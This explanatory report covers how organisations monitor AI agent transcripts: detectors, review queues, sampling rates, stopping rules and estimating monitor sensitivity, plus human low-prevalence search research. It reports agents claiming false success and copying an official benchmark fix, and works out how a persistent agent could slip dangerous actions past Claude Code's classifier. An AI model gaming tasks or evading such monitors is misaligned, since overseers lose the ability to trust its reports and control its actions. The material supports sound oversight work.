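The adjustment is necessary because the reported results imply very different test sets. When 45% of transcripts are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of transcripts can catch only 22% of the false successes. The judge's precision of 58% is also not much above the 45% that random flagging would achieve. The adjusted figures are rough because the judge flagged only about 20 transcripts at the 10% flagging rate. Advani estimates that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review, and the adjusted figures are near the lower end of that range.

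The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished, but the detector had learned from labelled examples that such language often accompanies failure. The detector would also take about 20 minutes to read a million transcripts, while the judge would need 46 days reading them one at a time.

The detector is harder to move to a new setting. It ranked a false success above a real one 83% of the time on tasks it had not seen. Detectors trained on airline transcripts and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, did so at most 70% of the time. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought a simpler version back to 79–83%. The company has 100 bad transcripts, so it might struggle to find that many examples.

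The detector's and judge's scores correlated at 0.41, and each caught some cases the other missed. But combining the scores raised the figure only from 83% to about 86%. Advani recommends using the detector to decide what to review, and checking the agent's claims directly against the database when the stakes are high. For this problem, the most useful second stage may be a database query instead of a larger model.

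### When people cannot keep up

At five minutes each, the 585 flags from the staged review would take one person about 49 hours to check. Whether one person can keep up depends on how often a new million transcripts arrives and how evenly the flags are spread. Suppose a reviewer can check 100 flags in an eight-hour day. In the simplest queueing model, where flags arrive at random and checks vary in length, a flag takes 24 minutes on average from arrival to decision if 80 arrive per day. The average rises to about an hour and a half at 95 per day and a full working day at 99, and at 100 or more the backlog keeps growing.

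A threshold that works on a quiet day can therefore overwhelm reviewers on a busy one. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers at Facebook, or four million posts per reviewer. They propose a threshold that rises with the queue. The system estimates the expected loss from deciding without a person, and sends the post for review only if that loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. If the weight were set so that each waiting transcript raised the threshold by $100, a transcript with an expected loss of $3,000 would go to people only while fewer than 30 similar ones were waiting.

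The expected loss can be low even when a post is almost certainly harmful, because the system can remove the post without asking anyone. A person adds little in that case, and is most useful when the system is likely to be wrong and the mistake would be serious. In simulations, this approach did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. But Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always judge correctly, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

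They also point out that a system learns only from the posts people review. If it wrongly clears one kind of post, it never receives the labels that would correct it. They therefore prioritize some posts because the labels would be informative, but allow only one such post in the queue at a time.

If reviewers have time for only 50 of the company's 585 flags and choose them at random, they will find about seven bad transcripts. They should start with the flags where a check is most valuable. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a check's value depends on the chance of an error, whether a person can still do anything about it, how much harm it would cause, and how much effort the check takes. In the paper's test, when reviewers could read 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure as ranking by review value, but it left more harm unaddressed. That result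 depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

A human reviewer can help only if they see the flag in time. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. That figure covers only the time until a case is sent, so any wait in the review queue adds to the delay.

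Delays can be much longer when no monitor is running. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar notes that the earliest of the three security-test incidents then known happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23 and found all three incidents the next day. Nearly all of the delay came before the review began, so reading faster would barely have shortened it.

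An organisation also has to decide in advance what happens to unread flags. It can let the agent continue, which keeps work moving but leaves any harm unchecked, or block the action until someone decides. It could also reduce the flow of work by pausing the agent when the backlog gets too long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a long-running model for a different reason, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

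In Claude Code's auto mode, a person takes over only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. After any other block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. With 0.4% of harmless actions blocked, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. However, a persistent agent gets several attempts. If the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that tries three in a row has about a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are probably not independent, since the classifier may make the same judgment about similar actions.

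### Setting the level of review by stakes and reversibility

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more robust monitoring when an agent's actions have high stakes, are hard to reverse, or use extensive abilities such as choosing its own tools. Scheduling a meeting is low-stakes, and an action in a test environment is reversible. Its examples of irreversible actions include financial transfers, deleted records and sent messages.

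How much to spend on review depends on how much a mistake would cost. If restoring a wrongly edited file costs $20, a $30 check by a person isn't worthwhile even if the edit is certain to be wrong. The strong monitor, at $0.20 per reading, could be worthwhile if more than about 1% of such edits were bad and its false flags cost nothing to resolve. For a transfer that could lose $1,000,000, a $30 check is worthwhile if the risk of that loss is above about 1 in 33,000.

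Reviewers can check a reversible action after it happens, so a queue does little harm as long as they find any mistake before other work depends on it. An irreversible action has to wait until it has been reviewed, so its review needs a short queue or a fast automated monitor.

Anthropic applies both ideas in auto mode. An agent can read files without a check because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, since version control lets the user inspect and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier before they run. Running a script can be dangerous even if writing it was harmless, so the classifier judges what the script would do. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

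Organisations can also monitor some types of activity more than others. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) lists the sampling rates in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One monitor reads 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A later stage filters out false positives and sends about 50 transcripts a week to people.

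At a sampling rate of 0.2%, even a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90 has less than a one in 500 chance of catching a single irreversible action. But if an agent does the same bad thing in 1,000 separate transcripts, the monitor has about an 83% chance of catching it at least once.

Using a low sampling rate also requires the organisation to know which activity is low-risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a contractor feedback system in which one setting had turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flags. Anthropic could scan what the contractors had written later only because it had kept the conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 ran that scan and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), people then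 read the 62 that did not come from deliberate safety testing and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help.

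## Testing a stopping rule and deciding when to reopen the search

However a company divides the reading, it should test its stopping rule on labelled material before relying on it. The company first writes down the rule, the target the rule has to meet, and what it will conclude when reading ends. It then fixes the monitor's model version, prompt and threshold. Next, it builds a test set of labelled items that were not used to develop the monitor or set the threshold. Finally, it replays the rule on the test set many times and reports how often the rule met its target and how much reading it required.

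If the company adjusts the prompt after seeing the results and retests on the same items, it starts fitting the monitor to those items. Mohl and colleagues revised the prompts of their benchmark scanners on one set of transcripts, froze the scanners, and measured their performance on another. Two benchmarks appeared in both sets, but with different tasks.

### Replaying the rule

A tester replays a review of a ranked pool by starting it again from a different first document or random sample, following the rule until the review ends, and using the labels to count the relevant documents left unread. The tester should report the share of replays that met the recall target and the recall in those that didn't, because an average can hide replays that fell far short. Suppose a rule with a 90% target reaches 100% recall in nine replays and 20% in the tenth. Its average is 92%, slightly better than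 a rule that reaches 91% every time. But a litigant runs the review only once, and with the first rule has a one in ten chance of leaving most of the relevant documents unfound.

The number of replays limits what the tester can claim. Twenty successes in a row are consistent with a rule that fails up to 14% of the time. In Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's comparison of stopping rules, the target method met its target on all 30 medical reviews, which alone would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. A thousand replays on one collection do not solve this problem, because they vary only the random sample. The tester also needs different collections, including some with poor rankings.

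The right measures depend on what the rule stops:

| Rule | What to replay | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a running transcript | Complete labelled transcripts, good and bad | Share of good transcripts that ever raise an alarm, share of bad ones caught, detection delay |
| Stopping in a ranked pool | Whole reviews, with different samples and collections | Share of runs that met the target, recall in the others, documents read compared with perfect stopping |
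| Ending repeated code scans | A fixed set of scans in many different orders | Confirmed flaws found before stopping, confirmed flaws that only later scans found, cost of each extra flaw |

### Measuring sensitivity when bad items are rare

All these measures need labelled bad items, and a random sample may contain hardly any. Reviewers can find more by sampling flagged and unflagged items separately and checking a larger share of the flagged ones. They then weight each checked item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten items.

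Suppose a monitor has read 10,000 transcripts and flagged 500. Reviewers check half of the flagged transcripts and about one in 19 of the others:

| | Transcripts | Checked | Weight | Bad ones found | Estimated total bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 500 | 250 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 500 | 19 | 2 | 38 |

The monitor's estimated sensitivity is 100 / 138, or 72%. Without the weights, the monitor would seem to have caught 50 of 52 bad transcripts, or 96%. But the estimate depends heavily on the two bad transcripts among the unflagged ones. If we allow only for chance in that count, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 42% to 96%.

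With only these two groups, the method can't estimate sensitivity reliably when bad transcripts are as rare as they are at the company with 100 in a million. The company's monitor caught 90 of the 100, a true sensitivity of 90%, and left 989,911 transcripts unflagged, including the other ten bad ones. A sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would contain one of those ten only about 1% of the time. That transcript would have a weight of about 990, which would bring the estimated sensitivity down to 8%. The rest of the time, the estimate would be 100%.

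Reviewers can do better by further dividing the unflagged transcripts by the monitor's scores, since most missed cases probably lie just below the threshold. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, oversampled the reports on which its model was unsure and drew randomly from those with very high and very low scores. It sampled only reports that an earlier filter had passed, so the sample could not measure what the filter missed.

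*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate how often users see prohibited content. Using risk scores to choose the sample raised the share of violations in it by a factor of 6 to 11. But relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, the setting that relied on them most produced a sample with 20% violations, but its confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a moderate setting. The sample contained very few low-scoring items, and their very large weights dominated the estimate.

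Dividing items into groups and favouring suspicious items within each group limits this risk. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this combination on a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate of about 1%. With 100 labels, the combination estimated the error rate with about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. On breast cancer data, the combination did better than random sampling, while favouring suspicious items without grouping did slightly worse. On another set of digits, however, the combination was less efficient than favouring suspicious items alone.

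### How the benchmark scanners performed

In their July 2026 study, Mohl and colleagues used this kind of sampling to test scanners for four benchmark flaws: tool failures, answers that the agent could find without doing the task, unclear instructions about the form of the answer, and tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners with the same prompts. The test transcripts came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), CORE-Bench (reproducing research), KernelBench (writing code for graphics chips), Tau2 (customer service) and CVE-Bench (exploiting security flaws).

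Five people graded transcripts from 0 to 3: 0 for no evidence of a flaw, 1 for possible evidence, 2 for a clear flaw that did not appear to affect the result, and 3 for a clear flaw that did. A grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and people made 742 checks across the four types of flaw. The table gives the weighted results, with 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity. "Either" means a flag from one model was enough.

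| Flaw | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | Specificity | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Specificity | Either: sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer available | 62 | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) | 0.84 | 0.42 (0.33–0.53) | 0.95 | 0.75 (0.63–0.88) | 0.80 |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) | 0.97 | 0.45 (0.27–0.70) | 0.89 | 0.61 (0.40–0.89) | 0.87 |
| Guessing | 19 | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) | 0.86 | 0.44 (0.29–0.64) | 0.94 | 0.93 (0.79–1.00) | 0.83 |
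| Tool failure | 10 | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) | 0.89 | 0.17 (0.00–0.46) | 0.92 | 0.78 (0.45–1.00) | 0.83 |

The best scanner was GPT-5.4 looking for guessable tasks. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.74 (0.59–0.86). The worst was Sonnet 4.6 looking for tool failures, at 0.14 (0.00–0.33). That scanner judged 87% of transcripts correctly, but tool failures were so rare that a scanner that never flagged anything would have been right more often.

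In one result, weighting lowered GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity to unclear answer format from 0.70 to 0.25. The scanner flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, but the weighted estimate implies that each case it missed represented about seven times as many transcripts as each case it caught. Its grades still agreed well with people's, scoring 0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. That measure penalises a difference of one grade only lightly, so it can be high even when a scanner gives a 1 to many transcripts that deserve a 2.

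The two models often disagreed for reasons specific to a benchmark. In CORE-Bench, setting up the software is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported setup difficulties as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated them as intended. In Tau2, one model plays a customer and talks to an agent. GPT-5.4 misclassified this conversation as a leak, and gave one transcript the worst grade because the simulated customer had revealed an order number. Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader both gave that transcript a 0.

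Accepting a flag from either model helped most where each caught cases the other missed. The estimates below assume that the scanners' rates hold for the company's million transcripts and that each check costs $50. For unclear answer format, adding GPT-5.4 to Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 16 more bad transcripts but raise 20,000 more false flags, which works out to about $60,000 per extra catch. For available answers, adding Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 would catch five more but raise 40,000 more false flags, or $400,000 per extra catch. Doing the same for guessing would add 30,000 false flags and catch nothing more. The confidence intervals are wide, so any of these gains could be much larger or smaller.

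Mohl and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' grades and rounding down, which reduces false flags. For available answers, this raised precision on the development transcripts to 0.79, from 0.52 for the better single model. On the test transcripts, precision was 0.64, hardly better than the 0.62 for Sonnet 4.6 alone, and sensitivity was only 0.39.

The intervals are wide because no flaw had the roughly 100 confirmed cases the researchers wanted for measuring sensitivity. Better sampling could not have solved this for tool failures, because the reported rates imply that only about 3–6% of the 895 transcripts scanned for them contained one. Reading every transcript would still have found far fewer than 100. A larger test set would have needed more benchmark runs or more benchmarks with known problems.

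The scanners were nevertheless useful for auditing benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, they found that agents could read some answers from the code that draws a graph. In SWE-bench Verified, they found an agent that had looked up the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Where people confirmed a flaw in a benchmark, the scanners had also flagged that flaw at an elevated rate. A benchmark flaw often recurs across many transcripts, so a scanner that misses half of them can still reveal it, but the same scanner is much less useful to a company that needs to find every bad transcript.

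### Planted cases and doubtful labels

When real bad items are scarce, testers can plant some. Mohl and colleagues did this during development, for example by giving agents the official solution and telling them not to reveal it. The agents often did the task honestly anyway, and sometimes failed, so the transcripts rarely showed anything wrong. When the researchers instead told agents to announce that they knew the answer, or to search for it online, the scanners almost always flagged the transcripts.

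A test made up of such announcements would make a monitor look better than it is, because real violations are seldom so obvious. Planted tool failures, such as a tool that always returns a server error, are also too easy, because the hard part of judging a real failure is knowing which errors the benchmark's designers intended. Planting can also fail to produce a bad item. When the researchers had a language model remove the format instructions from a set of tasks, only 13 of the 15 results they reviewed had a clear flaw. They left planted cases out of their performance figures. Planted cases are better used as a basic check, since a monitor that misses an obvious one is probably broken, but catching one is only weak evidence that the monitor works.

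Human labels can be wrong too. The graders reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some. The graders could also see the scanners' output for the test transcripts, which could have made them more likely to agree with a flag and less likely to notice flaws that both models missed. If so, the measured sensitivities are too high.

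Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers recognised about 3 percentage points more violations than a single trained reviewer and wrongly reported 1.3 to 1.9 points fewer harmless items. Errors of this size can badly distort a prevalence estimate when violations are rare. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a labeller who recognises 90% of violations and wrongly reports one harmless item in 1,000 would produce an estimate nearly twice the true value. At the company's prevalence, the same labeller's estimate would be almost eleven times the true value.

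If testers know the labeller's error rates, they can correct for them:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

But the company would need to know the false positive rate to within about one in 100,000. To show that the rate was that low, testers would need about 300,000 good transcripts with no wrong labels among them. Having a second person check every transcript that the first calls bad would take far less work. The test set needs the same second check. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, if one of the two bad transcripts found among the unflagged ones were really harmless, the estimated sensitivity would rise from 72% to 84%.

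### When thresholds meet new material

A threshold that works on one kind of material can fail on another. Mohl and colleagues kept the same threshold throughout, but GPT-5.4's false alarm rate for available answers rose from 7% on the development transcripts to 16% on the test transcripts. In CVE-Bench, both models flagged almost every transcript, probably because the task involves looking for information that someone has tried to protect. Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate for unclear answer format fell from 29% to 11%, but its sensitivity also fell, from 0.61 to 0.45.

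Stopping rules for document review have the same weakness. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam note that later work on the knee rule found other slope ratios more effective than the usual 6, and that the best ratio may depend on the recall target and the collection. A company should therefore test its rule on at least one kind of material that nobody used to develop it, and report results for each kind separately.

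If an agent or attacker deliberately conceals bad behaviour from the monitor, the statistical guarantees no longer hold.

### What should reopen a closed search

**A new model in the monitor.** Dobi and colleagues compared several language models as labellers on one policy. The share of violations the models recognised ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. The team therefore retests on an expert-labelled set at every model update, and keeps the model version fixed where the provider allows it.

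This retest needs no fresh labels if the material hasn't changed. Suppose the company has 100 confirmed bad transcripts, and the new monitor misses 12 that the old one caught but catches 2 that the old one missed. If the monitors were equally sensitive, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur less than 1% of the time, so the company should keep the old one.

If the company has too few labels for such a comparison, it can add them one at a time. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an updated model's accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. The method uses betting tests like those behind e-processes, so people can stop labelling as soon as the evidence is conclusive. Items on which both versions give the same answer need no label, because they cannot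 change the difference in accuracy.

Their results are also a reason not to label only the items that a model is unsure about. A standard method of this kind needed more labels as its guiding model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The method rarely chose items on which the model was confident, so an unexpected label on one of them would have carried a huge weight, and the test had to bet cautiously in case that happened.

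A company with rare bad items should run this comparison separately on confirmed bad items and on good ones, rather than on overall accuracy. If a new monitor missed all 100 of the company's bad transcripts, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, well within any ordinary tolerance.

A better monitor can also justify rescanning old material. The company's first search missed ten bad transcripts, which cost it $10 million. If a new monitor caught nine of them, the rescan would be worth doing even if the company spent $200,000 on model fees and $500,000 on checking another 10,000 flags. If the new monitor missed the same kinds of transcripts as the old one, it would find none of the ten. The company can get an early indication of how much the new monitor would catch by running it on any bad transcripts that the old one is known to have missed.

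**A new model in the agent.** If the agent gets a new model but the monitor stays the same, conclusions about the old transcripts still hold but don't apply to the new ones. To reset a simple alarm threshold, the company needs as many labeled transcripts from the new agent as the original calibration required. That is at least 99 safe transcripts for a 1% limit on false alarms, or at least 19 unsafe ones for a 5% limit on misses. To estimate sensitivity, the company also needs to label a new weighted sample of the new agent's flagged and unflagged transcripts.

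Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Dobi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the version that received the complete policy document recognised 10 percentage points more violations than the version with a high reasoning setting, and its false positive rate was 5 points higher. If the definition of a bad item is unchanged, the company can rerun the existing test set without new labels. If the definition has changed, some of the old labels are now wrong, and people have to relabel the items that the change could affect, starting with those close to the old dividing line. At Pinterest, experts review prompt and policy changes before they take effect, and the team relabels some earlier samples so that figures from before and after the change remain comparable.

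One missed case found by other means does not refute a review that claimed 90% recall, because that claim allows for some misses. The company should first find out at which step the case was missed. If the search never covered that transcript, as happened with the fourth incident in Anthropic's search of its security tests, the company should scan what was left out, and people need to label only what the scan flags. If a person dismissed a correct flag, someone should recheck a sample of similar dismissals.

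If the monitor read the transcript and cleared it, the company should look for others like it. If readers recognise every bad transcript, finding none in 59 of the same kind is enough to rule out a rate of 5% or more for that kind. If they find a second bad one, the company has reason to read all the transcripts of that kind.

Several cases from an outside source, such as customer complaints, give a rough check on sensitivity without any labelling. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90 would flag six or fewer out of ten such cases only about 1% of the time. This check may overstate sensitivity, because cases that customers notice may also be easier for the monitor to catch.

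**A shift in scores.** How much extra labelling a shift requires depends on how the scores are used. If they only help to choose which items people check, a shift makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the weights are right. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe loss of accuracy in the scores, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but its confidence interval became 63% wider. Restoring the original precision would have taken about 2.7 times as many labels. A moderate loss widened the interval by 27%, and correcting for that would have taken about 1.6 times as many.

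If the monitor flags items based on their scores, the company has to check the threshold itself, using the same numbers of labels as for a new agent. A fall in scores deserves as much attention as a rise, because a monitor that no longer detects bad items will also raise fewer flags.

A labelling error can also cause a shift. When Pinterest's measured prevalence moves by more than a set amount in a week, the system labels the same items again and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to experts. The team accepts the change as real only after these checks. If the model's labelling caused the shift, the team measures the model's error rates again and corrects the estimates for the affected days. People also label a random sample of items every day, so the team has recent human labels to compare with the model's when an alert arrives.

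## How human reviewers decide to stop looking

The people who check a monitor's flags and label its test sets also have to decide when to stop reading, usually by an unwritten rule. Psychologists have studied this decision mostly in visual search, where a person looks for a tumour in a scan or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes how an airport screener's attention goes first to things that resemble a threat, such as dark blue shapes that could be metal or orange ones that could be explosive. The screener judges these one at a time and, if none is a threat, has to decide when to give up and clear the bag, often after only about six seconds.

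A screener can miss a weapon by never looking at it, or by looking at it and judging it harmless. When people give up depends partly on how long they have searched and on mistakes they made with earlier images, so it changes with experience.

### What happens when targets are rare

In most laboratory studies of search, half the images contain a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools in artificial baggage images and varied how often a tool appeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that misses rose about fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

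Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the single session, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011). Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, since radiologists in a test session also know that someone is checking their answers.

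One kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, which could explain part of this large gap.

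A reader's sensitivity therefore depends on the setting, so an organisation cannot measure it on a convenient test set and use the figure elsewhere. If transcript reviewers, like the mammographers, had a sensitivity of 0.88 on a test set in which half the items are bad but only 0.70 in ordinary work, a clean sample sized for the first figure would carry a 9% risk of misleading them instead of the 5% they had accepted. The drop could well be larger or smaller for text, because all these experiments used images.

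### Why people miss rare targets

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. People may give up too soon, demand more evidence before saying "yes", or press the "nothing there" button out of habit.

The evidence for habit is the weakest. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Peltier and Becker point out in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) that other researchers could not reproduce this result, and that Mitroff later reported the effect. Chen and Howe think habit matters in easy searches but not in hard ones. When they let people correct their answers in a hard search, people changed only 2.8% of them.

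There is better evidence that people miss targets because they give up too soon. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker, where 10% of images contained a target, people had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. In their 2017 study, 141 students searched for a T among 24 similar shapes. Those who took longer before answering "absent" did much better at finding rare targets, with a correlation of 0.79 between time and accuracy. But this compares different people, and making the same person search longer may not have the same benefit.

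Demanding more evidence is different from searching less. Psychologists distinguish a reader's ability to tell targets from harmless items (also called sensitivity) from the reader's criterion, which is the amount of evidence the reader needs before saying "yes". The table shows how changing the criterion affects an invented reader with constant ability. The evidence ratio is how many times as likely the evidence must be if a target is present than if none is for the reader to say "yes".

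| Evidence ratio needed to say "yes" | Targets found | False alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 4.5 | 60% | 4% |
| 99 | 10% | 0.05% |

A stricter criterion can be rational. When only 1% of images contain a target, a reader makes the fewest total mistakes by demanding a likelihood ratio of 99, even though this means missing 90% of the targets. The rule that sets a monitor's threshold gives the same ratio if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but it gives a ratio of 1 if a miss is 99 times as bad. The low-prevalence effect is therefore most harmful where misses are much worse than false alarms and readers treat the two as closer to equal.

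Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that prevalence affects both how people judge each item and when they stop searching. As targets became rarer, people needed more evidence to call an item a target and answered "absent" sooner, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change.

### A search with nothing to quit

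If quitting early causes most of the misses, the effect should shrink when people cannot quit. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), using a continuous display. Shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, 24 at a time, each taking about six seconds to cross. People pressed a key when they saw the target and otherwise kept watching. Another group searched still images for six seconds each. The target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods, and nobody received feedback.

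The 193 people in the analysis found 48.4% of the more common targets and 43.5% of the rare ones. This gap was about as large in moving displays as in still ones, but people found fewer targets overall in moving displays, and only 37.3% of the rare ones. In a second experiment, 115 people looked for two targets at once, one present in 40% of periods and the other in 10%. They found 41.4% of the common targets and 36.8% of the rare ones, and again there was no clear difference in the gap between moving and still displays.

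A drop of five percentage points is much smaller than the fourfold rise in misses in the original work, but the difference in prevalence was also much smaller. Such small drops are hard to compare precisely, so quitting may still contribute to the effect in still images. But it cannot fully explain the effect, which also occurred when there was no trial to end.

A stricter criterion does not fully explain the result either. It should have reduced false alarms as well as detections, but Becker and colleagues found no clear effect of prevalence on false alarms in the first experiment. They suggest that rarity affects an earlier step. People first take in the whole scene roughly, then look closely only at items that stand out or resemble the target enough. If rarity raises the level of resemblance required, people examine fewer items even when they have no way to quit. Similarly, a weak monitor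 with its threshold set too high prevents the strong monitor from reading some of the bad transcripts.

### How feedback changes the criterion

A reviewer who learns the right answer after each item also learns how rare targets are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether this feedback makes the effect worse. The meta-analysis combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison is between a condition in which 1–30% of images contained a target and one in which 40–60% did.

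| Measure | Estimate, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stricter criterion when targets are rare | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.14 |
| Lower sensitivity when targets are rare | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra criterion shift with feedback after every trial | 0.97 | 0.08 to 1.86 |
| Extra criterion shift with feedback after each block | −0.14 | −0.55 to 0.27 |

The first two rows support the view that people mainly become stricter, not less able to recognise a target. The shift grew by about 0.5 standard deviations for every ten percentage points of difference in prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices.

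Feedback after every trial made the shift larger, probably because it almost always confirmed that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "absent" may start to wonder whether they are missing something. In some classification tasks, people without feedback begin to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. Reviewers who label transcripts for a vague problem such as "suspicious behaviour" could do the same, which would make the problem look more common than it is.

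The exact sizes are less certain than the direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the others lacked the necessary data. All the estimates for feedback after each block come from one publication. Most studies used a prevalence of 2–5%, and few went below 1%, so the meta-analysis provides little direct evidence about collections where one item in 10,000 is bad.

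Many reviewers never learn whether an item they cleared was bad, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect on these reviewers. But detection also fell in the 2024 experiments, where participants received no feedback, so a lack of feedback does not remove the danger.

### What researchers have tried

**Making people search more thoroughly.** Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing half the items first and the rest a second later. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that researchers hoped eye tracking would help because more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at. But showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not improve their search. People who naturally search for longer do better, but researchers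 have not produced the same benefit by making people search for longer or cover more of the image.

Studies conflict on whether double reading reduces misses. In experiments by Wolfe and others in 2007, two searchers together missed about as many targets as the better of the two, because they tended to miss the same ones. Kunar and others later found that pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers in a laboratory version of mammogram reading. If two readers each miss 30% of targets independently, both will miss only 9%. But if a third such reader settles disagreements, the team will miss about 22%, because two of the three must now spot a target.

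**Bursts of common targets.** The 2007 work also tested a more successful method, in which people searched 1,000 baggage images without feedback, 2% of them with a target, interspersed with ten blocks of 40 images that had targets half the time and did give feedback. Misses among the rare targets fell to the level seen with common ones, but false alarms rose, and sensitivity stayed about the same. In later studies with baggage screeners and with specialists who read cervical smears, bursts also improved sensitivity. But the ten blocks added 40% to the number of images, and Chen and Howe note that the benefit wears off within a few dozen images.

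Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by planting targets throughout the work. They compared two protocols that gave each observer the same number of images. Under the first, two observers searched every image and a reviewer settled disagreements. Under the second, one observer searched each image, which left time for extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and the observers knew that the extra images were the reason.

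In the first experiment, planting probably increased both detections and false alarms, with odds of about 9 to 1 and 6 to 1 in favour of an increase. The odds that it improved sensitivity were only about 3 to 1. In the second, which used shapes more like tumours, detections and false alarms both rose and sensitivity was about the same. With only seven pairs of observers in each experiment, a modest advantage for either protocol could have gone unnoticed. The workloads were also unequal, at least in the first experiment, where observers took an average of 22.8 seconds with planting to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds with double reading. Chen and Howe decided that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

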